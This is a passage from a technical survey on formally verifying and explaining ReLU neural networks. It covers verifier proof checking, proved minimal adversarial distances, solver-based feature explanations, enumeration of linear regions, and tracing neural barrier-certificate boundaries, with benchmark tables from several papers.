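NeuralSAT solved more queries and was faster, averaging 76 seconds for each property it proved. However, fewer than half of its results ended with a checked proof, partly because it produced no proof for 55 of them. Its proofs also require more work from the checker, which has to solve a mixed-integer problem in floating-point arithmetic for each leaf. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes this format, which records only the activation patterns at the leaves. This makes proofs compact and lets different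 verifiers share one checker, but users have to trust the optimiser inside that checker. General SMT solvers that produce Alethe proofs are no substitute. In a preliminary test, one of them, cvc5, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

The checks caught errors. On a set of 20 queries about neural controllers, Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs. In another case, PICID reported "unsatisfiable" where Marabou had found a solution, and the proof contained marked gaps at the steps PICID could not justify. Users can use such gaps to find where the search may have gone wrong.

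PICID's proofs don't cover the preprocessing that simplifies each query before the search starts. On a benchmark of language classifiers, preprocessing settled 46 of the 246 properties that PICID verified without parallel search, so those 46 results have no proof to check. The proof checker, Carcara, has not itself been formally proved correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that has, for Marabou's own proof format. This checker doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it is currently limited to small networks.

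## What can a solver prove about the boundary near one input?

A single verification query shows whether the boundary enters a given set. A series of queries around one input can also show how far away the boundary is, which features keep the input on its side of the boundary, and how large a region around the input receives the same class. This section uses the point (0.9, 0.1), where f is 0.3, as an example.

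### Distance by binary search

A binary search narrows down the distance from the input to the boundary. It keeps a lower bound, which starts at zero, and an upper bound, which starts at the distance to any known adversarial example. Each query halves the gap between them. The solver checks whether a box around the input, with a radius halfway between the bounds, contains an input with another class. If it finds one, the halfway radius becomes the new upper bound. If it proves that none exists, the halfway radius becomes the new lower bound.

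For (0.9, 0.1), suppose the known adversarial example is (0.5, 0.1), where f is −0.1. It is 0.4 away in the maximum norm, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate. As before, the query at 0.2 finds the corner (0.7, 0.3). The query at 0.1 ends in a proof, because x1 − x2 is at least 0.6 throughout that box. At 0.15 the box just touches the boundary at (0.75, 0.25), which counts as a change. After nine queries the gap is below 0.001, and the distance is 0.15 to that precision. The Euclidean distance to the same boundary point is 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. A solver restricted to linear arithmetic can't search for this distance in the same way, because finitely many linear inequalities can't describe a round ball exactly.

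Carlini, Katz and colleagues ran this search with Reluplex in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), using a small classifier for MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel handwritten digits. The network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and classified 97 per cent of digits correctly. For each of ten images, they looked for the nearest input that the network assigns to each of the nine other digits, so the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of the nine results. They started each search from an adversarial example found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gradient-based method, because a closer start reduces the number of slow queries. They repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained copy of the network, and with a second measure of distance, the sum of the changes to all pixels.

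| Training | Distance measure | Searches finished, of 90 | Average distance found by the attack | Average proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | largest change | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| adversarial | largest change | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| ordinary | sum of changes | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| adversarial | sum of changes | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

The averages cover only the finished searches. The sum of changes is harder partly because encoding it requires an absolute value, and so one extra ReLU, for each of the 784 pixels. Carlini and colleagues could not explain why the adversarially trained network was easier to analyse. They suspected that fewer of its neurons change state on the way to the adversarial example, but found no significant difference.

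We can measure an attack's error by comparing the distance it finds with the proved minimum. In the maximum norm, the attack's examples were on average about 12 per cent further from the input than the minimum. In many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the attack's distance, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

A solver can also measure how well a defence works, and the result holds against every future attack. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of these cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer, by an average of 12.8 per cent. The factor could well be different for cases where the solver did not finish on both networks, since the average for all finished searches on the adversarially trained network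 was higher, at 0.193.

### Distance by growing a ball

Binary search involves solving a few hard problems, normally each from scratch. GeoCert, from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), solves many easy ones instead. It starts in the linear region that contains the input and works outwards through neighbouring regions until it reaches the boundary.

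The method relies on a proof by Jordan and colleagues that any two regions that touch share a complete face of each, as tiles do when no corner meets the middle of another tile's edge. Each wall of a region therefore leads to at most one other region. For almost all choices of weights, exactly one neuron changes state at each wall. The worked example is an exception, because both of its neurons change state on the diagonal.

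1. GeoCert computes the distance from the input to each wall of its region and puts the walls in a queue, nearest first. Any part of the decision boundary inside the region counts as a wall.
2. It takes the nearest wall from the queue. If that wall belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the answer.
3. Otherwise GeoCert enters the region behind the wall, adds that region's walls to the queue, and returns to step 2.

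From (0.9, 0.1), the first relevant wall is a boundary piece, at a Euclidean distance of 0.212. From (0.5, 0.4), the nearest wall is the diagonal, at 0.071. GeoCert crosses it and adds the upper boundary piece, at 0.424, to the queue. The next wall in the queue is the lower boundary piece, at 0.283, and the search ends there because this wall is part of the boundary. Finding the distance to a wall takes one linear program in the maximum norm, or one quadratic program with linear constraints in the Euclidean norm.

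Each wall that GeoCert takes from the queue gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, because the search has already covered everything nearer. A user who stops early still has a proved bound. Two refinements reduce the work. Any adversarial example found during the search limits how far it has to look, which rules out many walls without a linear program. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the gap between two scores can change with distance, so the boundary must be far from any place where the gap is large. Adding this estimate of the remaining distance to the distances in the queue steers the search away from such places.

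Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. In the maximum norm, GeoCert took 1.3 seconds per image on a network with 70 hidden neurons, and a mixed-integer solver took 0.9. On a network with 40 hidden neurons, GeoCert took 4.0 seconds and the solver 0.7. For Euclidean distance on the 40-neuron network, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds and the solver 5.8. GeoCert can take longer on a smaller network because its running time depends on how many regions lie between the input and the boundary, which the number of neurons limits only indirectly.

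On a network with 60 hidden neurons, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had always proved a larger distance by then. For one image, it had reached 2.25, compared with 2.0 for the mixed-integer solver and 1.78 for Fast-Lip, a quick approximate method. The comparison slightly favors GeoCert, because the mixed-integer solver tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported 2.25.

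### Features that suffice for the class

The distance to the boundary does not show which input features matter. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) formulates that question as a problem for a solver. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values force the class, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing this guarantee. The name comes from abduction, reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it.

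The algorithm begins with every feature fixed at its current value. It goes through the features in turn, freeing each one and using the solver to check whether the class can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes the feature again; otherwise the feature stays free. The algorithm never needs to retest a feature it has fixed again, because freeing more of the others can only make a change of class easier. An input with d features therefore takes d queries.

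In the worked example, fixing x1 at 0.9 and freeing x2 lets the solver choose x2 = 0.9, where f is −1/2, so x1 = 0.9 alone doesn't determine the class. Fixing only x2 at 0.1 doesn't determine it either, because x1 could also be 0.1. The only abductive explanation of (0.9, 0.1) is therefore the whole input.

*VeriX* (2022) makes explanations more informative by letting the free features move only within a chosen radius ε. At (0.9, 0.1), if ε is below 0.15, both features can be freed and the explanation is empty. If ε is above 0.3, the explanation again needs both values. In between, one value is enough, and which one depends on the order of the tests. With ε = 0.2, freeing x1 first leaves the class unchanged, but freeing x2 as well could change it, so the explanation is x2 = 0.1. Testing x2 first gives x1 = 0.9. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) also notes that one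 input can have several minimal explanations.

Minimal here means that no feature can be dropped from the set. A smaller set may still exist, and ruling that out is much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest set. Each counterexample identifies a group of features, at least one of which the set must include. The algorithm proposes the smallest set that meets this requirement for every group found so far, and the solver either confirms it or supplies a new counterexample. In the worst case this takes exponentially many queries.

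Most systems therefore use the quick algorithm and choose the order carefully, testing first the features that seem to matter least. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, presents VeriX+, which ranks features by propagating bounds through the network and speeds up the search by freeing whole groups of features at once. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban measured the effect of the order in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025). On a network with 100 ReLUs that classifies traffic signs, explanations kept an average of 852 features with the original VeriX order and 287 with the best order.

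Their own system, FaVeX, also reduces the time spent on queries. It frees groups of features by binary search until the first single feature fails, then continues one feature at a time, because large groups rarely succeed after that. It reuses the case splits from the previous query, which differs by only about one feature. Before running the full verifier, it also tries a quick attack that starts from the input that came closest to being a counterexample in the previous query and changes only the newly freed feature. The table gives averages on MNIST.

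| ReLUs in the network | Radius ε | Pixels in the explanation, of 784 | Of these, undecided | Time, one pixel at a time | Time, FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not reported | 183 s | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not reported | 243 s | 48 s |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 19 min | 10 min |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 133 min | 74 min |

The undecided pixels are those for which the verifier ran out of time. Under the usual definition, such a pixel counts as part of the explanation and stays fixed. On the two larger networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, the computation took up to seven hours per image. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in every explanation was there because of a timeout.

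De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition to put undecided pixels in a separate group and leave them free in later queries. The verifier then has a larger set to search for counterexamples, and it finds many more. Fixing all the listed pixels still guarantees the class. The claim that each pixel is needed becomes weaker, however, because a decisive pixel may change the class only in combination with undecided ones. An explanation that covers 457 of 784 pixels is also hard to read. De Palma and colleagues argue that the decisive pixels, 207 on average, are the informative part, and they show an image in which these pixels trace a plausible change from one digit to another. The figures for the largest network are averages over only three images, and its designers had trained it to be easy to verify.

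Another way to save time is to shrink the network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons that behave similarly on the inputs in question and runs the queries on the resulting smaller network. A set of features that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original, provided the smaller network allows every output the original can produce. If the merged network is too coarse, some features will look necessary when they aren't, and the method has to refine the network.

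### Regions extracted from a proof

A list of fixed features describes a flat slice of the input space, or a box if the other features may vary only within ε. Neither shape fits a slanted boundary well. Labbaf and colleagues allow any formula over the inputs, as long as the network assigns the class being explained to every input that satisfies it. They call such a formula a space explanation and obtain it from the solver's proof by Craig interpolation, a technique from mathematical logic.

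When two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both. Let A state that the input is the given point, and let B encode the network, the input ranges and the condition that the class differs from that of the given point. A and B share only the input variables, so the interpolant constrains only the inputs. Because it contradicts B, every input within the ranges that satisfies it receives the original class.

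In the worked example, A is x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, and B contains the network and f ≤ 0. A ReLU's output is never negative and never below its input, so B implies that

x1 − x2 = z1 ≤ h1 ≤ h1 + h2 = f + 1/2 ≤ 1/2.

But A implies that x1 − x2 = 0.8. The proof of the contradiction consists of these two facts about x1 − x2, and an interpolant can lie anywhere between them. Taking A's side gives the region x1 − x2 ≥ 0.8. Negating B's side gives x1 − x2 > 1/2, which is the whole lower triangle of the positive class, up to the boundary. The midpoint gives x1 − x2 ≥ 0.65. By contrast, an axis-aligned box can cover at most half of the triangle.

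Labbaf and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation on a network with 13 medical inputs and 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack:

| Explanation | Solver calls | Time per patient | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abductive | 13 | 0.08 s | 38% | 8.1 |
| a range for each feature | 40.4 | 0.53 s | 79% | 9.3 |
| interpolation | 1 | 0.04 s | 100% | 51 |

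Interpolation is the fastest because it needs only one call, but its formulas are long. The solver can often shorten them by dropping constraints that the contradiction doesn't need. With one of the interpolation algorithms, this cut the average from 51 constraints to 3.8 but took 17 seconds per patient. When Labbaf and colleagues compared interpolated regions with those that give a range for each feature, neither kind contained the other. A user can also start interpolation from an existing explanation of another kind instead of a single point, and the result then contains that explanation.

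On a network with 40 hidden neurons that estimates obesity levels, interpolation took about 0.3 seconds per person and gave around 46 constraints. On an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, it took about 10 seconds and typically gave 209. On the same MNIST network, the interpolation algorithm that aims for the largest regions produced formulas with 67,331 constraints on average, while the one that aims for the smallest returned only the original image. Attempts to shorten most of the MNIST formulas ran out of time.

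The number of inputs affects interpolation less than it affects VeriX, which needs one query per pixel. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while that of their interpolation tool stayed fairly stable. But their tool slowed down more than VeriX as the number of hidden layers grew from one to four, probably because it uses a general-purpose SMT solver without any of the techniques that specialised verifiers use for ReLU networks.

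*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the method by letting the user add configurations of internal neurons to the encoding. An earlier adaptation, *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020), replaces logical implication with statistical inference and typically explains a prediction through the activations of a hidden layer. Its explanations are short and often precise, but they are not proofs.

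### Using gradients to reach larger networks

Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, tried to extend SMT-based explanation to networks far too large to encode in full. They first tested the full encoding on an MNIST network with 32 hidden neurons. The Z3 solver had to find the smallest set of pixels that preserves the class when all others are set to zero. With an hour per image, it succeeded on 34 of 100 images, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 41).

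The SMUG method encodes only the first layer for the solver. It scores each first-layer neuron with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients of the predicted class's score as the neurons' outputs grow from zero to their actual values. It then selects the highest-scoring neurons, 3,000 in the main experiment. The solver looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps all of these neurons active when the remaining pixels are zero. SMUG worked on Inception-v1, an image classifier with 1,000 classes and inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, because the constraints leave out the later layers. The selected pixels covered about 17 per cent of the image on average, compared with 43 per cent for all pixels connected to the selected neurons.

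The constraints don't include the network's final output, so the solver proves only that the selected neurons stay active. The network may still assign the masked image to another class. Even the full encoding would have given a weaker guarantee than an abductive explanation, because it sets the missing pixels to zero and doesn't consider their other possible values. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues criticize attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients for the same lack of mathematical guarantees.

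Sahoo and colleagues left out the final class partly because a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so they consider the network's answer on it unreliable. The concern is reasonable, but leaving out the class means that the evidence for SMUG has to come from measurements instead of proof. They cropped each image to the highlighted area and scored how small the crop was and how confidently the network still recognised it. SMUG scored better than the gradient-based methods they compared it with. They also showed that this score can mislead. A brute-force search for the best-scoring crop beat SMUG, but in one test image it picked out a small copy of a cat that had almost no influence on the classification.

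### Do local facts add up?

Each of these results concerns the neighbourhood of one input, so arguably no number of them describes the boundary as a whole. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their distances hold only for the inputs they tested, and that how to choose inputs that represent a network's behaviour remains an open question. The seven cases in which adversarial training made things worse show how misleading a handful of points could be. Covering the input space with small boxes is infeasible, because MNIST would require at least 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, boxes with a radius of 0.1.

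Most of the input space matters little in practice, because nearly all of it consists of images that look like static. A user who wants to know whether small perturbations can change how the network classifies a particular stop sign needs only the local answer. A large random sample of realistic inputs could also be used to estimate how often such inputs lie close to the boundary. But neither the local answer nor the estimate is enough for someone who wants to know where the boundary runs through the whole space.

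Interpolation offers a more direct answer because its regions need not be small. Labbaf and colleagues report that one explanation often covers many data points, and that users can merge explanations of the same class. In the worked example, interpolation from (0.9, 0.1) can give x1 − x2 > 1/2, and from (0.1, 0.9) it can give x2 − x1 > 1/2. With one more query, the solver proves that no input outside both regions has f > 0, so the two local explanations together describe the positive class exactly.

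In principle, the same procedure would work for any ReLU network. It finds an input that no explanation covers yet, explains it, and repeats until the solver proves that every input is covered. The difficulty is the number of rounds required. When explanations are as long as those for MNIST, each round also makes the next query harder, because the solver must exclude every region found so far. Labbaf and colleagues leave an algorithm for approximating the whole boundary to future work.

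## How can the whole boundary be traced region by region?

GeoCert walks from one linear region to the next and stops when it reaches the nearest boundary point. A walk finds the whole boundary if it visits every region and checks each one for a piece of the boundary.

### Crossing from one region to the next

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) describes the procedure as exploring an expanding front of polyhedra. Adapted to record the boundary, it runs as follows.

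1. Run the network on any input, note the activation pattern, and write down the region's inequalities: zⱼ ≥ 0 for each active neuron j and zⱼ ≤ 0 for each inactive one, where zⱼ is the neuron's input as an affine function of x.
2. Add the equation v·x + a = 0 to these inequalities and check with a linear program whether they have a common solution. If they do, record the boundary piece.
3. For each neuron, test whether its inequality forms a wall of the region, known as a facet. A linear program drops that inequality, keeps the others, and looks for a point that violates it. If no such point exists, the inequality is redundant.
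4. For each facet, flip the state of the matching neuron and put the new pattern in a queue, unless it has appeared before.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

Flipping one neuron's state is normally enough because its input is zero on the wall, so its output is zero whether it counts as active or inactive. Later neurons therefore receive the same values from both sides and keep their states at the wall. Their affine functions do change, so the program has to recompute their inequalities in the new region.

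The worked example shows two ways the trace can fail. At (0.9, 0.1), neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, which gives the inequalities x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x2 − x1 ≤ 0. These are the same inequality, so each makes the other redundant, and a program that drops both would conclude that the diagonal is not a wall. If the program drops only one and flips neuron 1, it reaches the pattern with both neurons inactive, which holds only on the diagonal. Flipping neuron 2 as well leads to the upper triangle, but a program that discards flat regions would stop before that and miss half the square.

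For a network with N hidden neurons, each region takes about N + 1 linear programs, each with d variables and roughly N constraints. This is a modest amount of computation, but it has to be repeated for every region. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) argues that marching avoids the exponential complexity of listing all 2ᴺ patterns, because many of them are very rare or occur only far outside the system's operating range. Marching skips patterns that occur nowhere, but there can still be millions that do occur.

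Marching also uses less memory. Each region it reaches is final, so the program can process it immediately and keep only its pattern. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) points out that layer-by-layer methods must store every intermediate polyhedron until the end, since a later neuron may still split it.

### Subdividing the input space layer by layer

Despite the memory cost, several of the fastest tools work layer by layer. They begin with one polygon or box, cut it wherever a first-layer neuron changes state, then cut the resulting regions in the same way for each later layer. They treat the output f as a last neuron, and its cuts are the decision boundary.

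*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) traces the boundary region by region on a two-dimensional slice through the input space. Each first-layer neuron changes state along a straight line in the slice. SplineCam computes where these lines cross each other and the edges of the starting polygon, builds a planar graph from the crossings, and searches it for the cycles that enclose single regions. Within each region, the next layer's neurons also change state along straight lines, so the same routine applies. A set of k lines creates at most on the order of k² regions, far fewer than the 2ᵏ possible activation patterns.

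Restricting the search to a slice makes it feasible for large networks. For a randomly initialised network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 neurons, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. Humayun and colleagues replaced its max-pooling with average pooling for simplicity, so the result is exact for the modified network.

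The architecture also affects how much work the tracing takes. On the same slice through a set of MNIST images, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so each set of weights cuts the slice many times.

SplineCam computes the boundary exactly within the slice, so it can produce any number of images that lie on it. Some images on the boundary between the digits 2 and 3 looked clearly like a 3, which suggests that the network had misplaced that part of the boundary. The method cannot show pieces of the boundary that do not intersect the slice. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves extending the method efficiently to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

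Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, works in any number of dimensions by keeping track of corners and edges instead of regions. In d dimensions, up to 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions typically share an edge. A method that cuts each region separately therefore computes the same new corner up to 2ᵈ⁻¹ times. Berzins's method cuts each edge only once:

1. Evaluate the next neuron's input z at every corner found so far.
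2. If z has opposite signs at the two ends of an edge, the neuron cuts that edge. Since z is affine along the edge, linear interpolation gives the exact position of the new corner.
3. Join new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face. The signs of all earlier neurons show which corners these are.

In the worked example, suppose the program has already divided the unit square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output f is −1/2 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1/2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since f has opposite signs at the two ends of each side, interpolation puts a new corner at each side's midpoint. The diagonal has f = −1/2 at both ends, so the boundary does not cross it. Joining the new corners within each triangle gives the segments from (1/2, 0) to (1, 1/2) and from (0, 1/2) to (1/2, 1), which are the whole decision boundary. The earlier cut along the diagonal would need special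 treatment, however, because Berzins assumes that no neuron changes state exactly at an existing corner, and the diagonal passes through two corners.

The running time is in principle proportional to the number of corners, but the current program is slightly slower because it sorts lists at one step. On a single graphics card, the program handled complexes with millions of corners and edges in seconds. In two dimensions, it was on average 20 times faster than SplineCam, which stores its graphs on the CPU. Berzins tested networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and up to ten inputs. Memory was the main limit, and Berzins concludes that the method is impractical above eight inputs even for small networks.

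### Enumeration in more dimensions and other architectures

AffineLens, by Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), combines subdivision with marching. It uses linear programs to find which neurons of the next layer change state inside each region produced by the earlier layers. It then marches from one subregion to the next across the walls those neurons create. For every subregion, it stores a shortened list of inequalities and the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. The method also covers convolutions, batch normalisation, average pooling and residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output.

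Wei and colleagues prove that the march misses no subregion. The parent region is convex, so a straight line between points in any two subregions stays inside the parent. If the line crosses several walls at once, shifting one endpoint slightly makes it cross them one at a time. The march can then move through the subregions along the line, from one endpoint to the other.

For d inputs and ℓ layers of equal width n, their worst-case bound on the number of linear programs grows as ℓ·n^(dℓ+1), which is exponential in both d and ℓ. The measured counts are far below this bound but still rise steeply with d. A network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons had 742 regions with two inputs, 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. Visiting every region of the five-input network at 65 linear programs per region would take about 140 million linear programs. Wei and colleagues counted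 all the regions for at most five inputs, although they describe AffineLens as suited to high-dimensional input spaces. They acknowledge that the growing number of regions and the repeated linear programs may prevent its use on very wide or deep networks.

The algorithm in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) assigns each neuron a state, derives the resulting inequalities and checks whether any input satisfies them, instead of moving from one region to its neighbours. The assignments form a tree with one level per layer. If the inequalities become contradictory at some layer, the algorithm abandons every assignment that has the same states up to that layer. Skip connections, which feed the output of an early layer directly into a later one, change only the formulas that produce the inequalities.

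This pruning works only between layers. Within a layer of n neurons, each node of the tree has 2ⁿ branches, and the algorithm as written tries them all. That is manageable for the layers of four to six neurons in the reported region counts, but a layer of 64 would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ branches, even if the network had only two inputs. A marching method would visit only the few hundred combinations that occur.

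| Method | Inputs | Hidden layers | Size of the result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplineCam | 2, as a slice of 8,002 | one of 1,000 neurons | 132,000 regions | 134 s |
| SplineCam | 2, as a slice through images | VGG16 | 1,000 regions | about 7 min |
| Berzins | up to 10, impractical above 8 | four layers of 10 to 40 | millions of corners and edges | seconds |
| AffineLens | 5 | one of 64 | 2,149,855 regions | not reported |
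| AffineLens | 4 | four of 32 | 2,294,901 regions | not reported |
| Joyce and Verschelde | 2 | six of 5, with skip connections | 207 regions on average | not reported |

Joyce and Verschelde also found that skip connections increase the number of regions in untrained networks. In their largest setting, 50 random networks with skip connections averaged 207 regions, compared with 118 for 50 without. Wei and colleagues saw a larger difference in trained networks, where four residual connections raised the count from 7,026 to 21,263. Most modern image classifiers have such connections, so they would probably require more work than region counts from plain networks suggest.

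### Following only the boundary

Most regions contain no piece of the boundary, so a program that traces only the boundary can try to skip them. Berzins proposes a test for skipping them during subdivision. If each later neuron, including the output, has the same sign at both ends of an edge, none of them will cut that edge and the program can delete it. For a network that represents the outline of a rabbit in two dimensions, the test reduced the final number of edges from 2,576 to 228.

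A more selective form of marching crosses a wall only where the boundary does. To test the wall of neuron j, the program checks whether some x in the region satisfies both v·x + a = 0 and zⱼ = 0. If so, the boundary continues into the next region. Otherwise the program ignores the wall. Analytic Marching, which Lei and Jia published in 2020, follows a surface in three dimensions this way, moving from each flat face to the next across their common edge. The amount of computation then depends on the number of boundary pieces instead of the number of regions.

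The fullest tests of this idea come from control engineering. A barrier function assigns a number to each state of a moving system, such as the position and heading of a drone, and its zero level separates the states classified as safe from the rest. If the system never moves outwards at any point on the zero level, it cannot leave the safe side. When the barrier function is a ReLU network, this condition must be checked across the whole zero level, or at least the part that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. The network's inputs are the few numbers that describe the state, so the dimension is low enough to trace the zero level exactly.

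*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats systems in which a controller can choose an action at each moment. It takes one state known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a region that the zero level crosses. From there it flips one neuron at a time, using the wall test above. To save time, it can replace the region in that test with a surrounding box. The box may admit false neighbours, so another linear program then checks whether the zero level enters the region behind the wall. For each piece, SEEV first tries simple conditions that guarantee safety, and uses an exact non-linear solver only if they fail. It also checks the places where several pieces meet, because the barrier function has no single gradient there.

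Zhang and colleagues compared SEEV with an exact method that Zhang, Wu, Vorobeychik and Clark published in 2023. They also tried the general-purpose solvers Z3 and dReal (which handles non-linear functions such as sines), with a three-hour limit.

| System | Inputs | Hidden layers | Boundary regions | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a polynomial test system | 2 | two of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
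| Drone avoiding a tree | 3 | one of 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| Spacecraft approaching a target | 6 | four of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s |
| Eighth-order linear system | 8 | four of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h |

SEEV was between 5 and about 190 times faster than the 2023 method wherever both finished. Z3 and dReal finished none of the problems that Zhang and colleagues could apply them to. The network with 1,024 neurons was the quickest of the four to verify because its zero level crosses only 15 regions, so the number of neurons alone predicts verification time poorly. The speed-ups combine the effects of boundary tracing and the simpler safety conditions, which the experiment does not separate.

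SEEV can also simplify the boundary during training by penalizing the network when nearby points close to the zero level have different activation patterns. Because patterns change abruptly, the penalty uses a smoothed version of them that gradient descent can work with. On the spacecraft problem with four layers of 8 neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the part of the safe region that the barrier function covers. In one of the drone networks, the covered part shrank by about 6 per cent. With two layers of 16 neurons and no penalty, the spacecraft network had so many boundary regions that verification ran out of time. It had 204,175 under a weak penalty and 13,930 under the strongest.

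*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* deals with systems whose motion is fixed, with no controller left to choose. It combines three of the techniques described so far:

1. It halves the line between a point with f > 0 and a point with f < 0 until the two ends are very close, then computes interval bounds for the small box around them. The bounds settle most neurons, and the program tries both states of the rest until it finds a region with a boundary piece.
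2. It traces the boundary from that region. At each wall that the boundary crosses, a linear program returns a point x on both. The program then tries every pattern that is possible at x, counting a neuron with input zero as both active and inactive. It can therefore cross walls where several neurons change state together, as both neurons do on the diagonal of the worked example.
3. For each piece, it asks a solver whether the system moves outwards anywhere on it. If g(x) is the system's velocity, this means finding x in the region with v·x + a = 0 and v·g(x) < 0.

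For a linear system, the last question is a linear program. For a polynomial system, Z3 can in principle decide it. For systems with functions such as sine, dReal can prove that no violation exists, but a violation it reports may be due to its numerical tolerance. In the experiments, the program first searched for violations in non-linear systems with an ordinary optimiser and used dReal only if the optimiser found none.

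The method needs fewer checks than its 2023 predecessor, which examined every combination of regions that meet at a boundary point, up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations for k regions. A new theorem about the corners of the boundary shows that, for fixed motion, checking each boundary piece separately, with its edges included, is enough. The condition is also necessary, so a violation proves that the system can leave the safe set. The 2023 method could only confirm a certificate or leave the question open.

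The new method settled all 24 test cases, confirming 17 certificates and refuting 7. The 2023 method confirmed 5, all with two inputs, and crashed on 6. When both methods finished, the new one was usually between 2 and 30 times faster. It was slightly slower in one two-dimensional case (205 seconds against 198), although the paper describes it as consistently faster.

Tracing soon becomes slow as networks grow. On a system with four inputs, a network with two layers of 12 neurons took 55 seconds, two layers of 16 took 525 seconds, and two layers of 24 took more than six hours. With six inputs, two layers of 12 neurons already took almost nine hours. Tracing skips the regions away from the boundary, but the number of regions on the boundary also grows quickly with the network's width and the number of inputs.

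### Pieces that do not touch

Following the boundary can miss part of it, unlike visiting every region, because a decision boundary can consist of several separate parts. Suppose a tracer starts from (0.9, 0.1), where f is 0.3, and (0.5, 0.5), where f is −0.5. The line between them crosses the boundary at (0.75, 0.25), in the lower triangle. The only wall between this triangle and the rest of the square is the diagonal, where f is −0.5, so the boundary doesn't cross it and the tracer stops. It has found the lower segment but missed the upper one, and its output doesn't show that anything is missing.

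The subdivision methods and AffineLens avoid this problem by searching every region of their domain, and Joyce and Verschelde's algorithm avoids it by covering all the assignments. Berzins's pruning does not need to reach one part of the boundary from another. It discards much of the space but is still complete, because it deletes an edge only when no later neuron can cut it.

The two barrier methods rely on assumptions about connectedness instead. SEEV assumes that the starting states form one connected set and the unsafe states another, and it traces the connected part of the zero level that separates them. If either set has several parts, it repeats the search for each part. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* proves that its tracer finds every piece if the whole boundary is connected. It adds that a safety proof needs only one connected part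 of the safe set, and that the tracer finds the complete boundary of such a part.

The worked example shows that this last claim depends on the boundary being connected. Let the safe set be the band where f ≤ 0, which is connected but has two separate edges. Suppose the system starts near the centre of the square and the unsafe states lie in the lower right corner. The tracer finds the lower segment and checks that the system never leaves the band across it. The system might still leave across the upper segment, so the claim that it always stays in the band could be false. But it can't reach the unsafe corner without crossing the lower segment, so the proof of safety still holds, provided the tracer's two starting points come from the starting states and the unsafe states.

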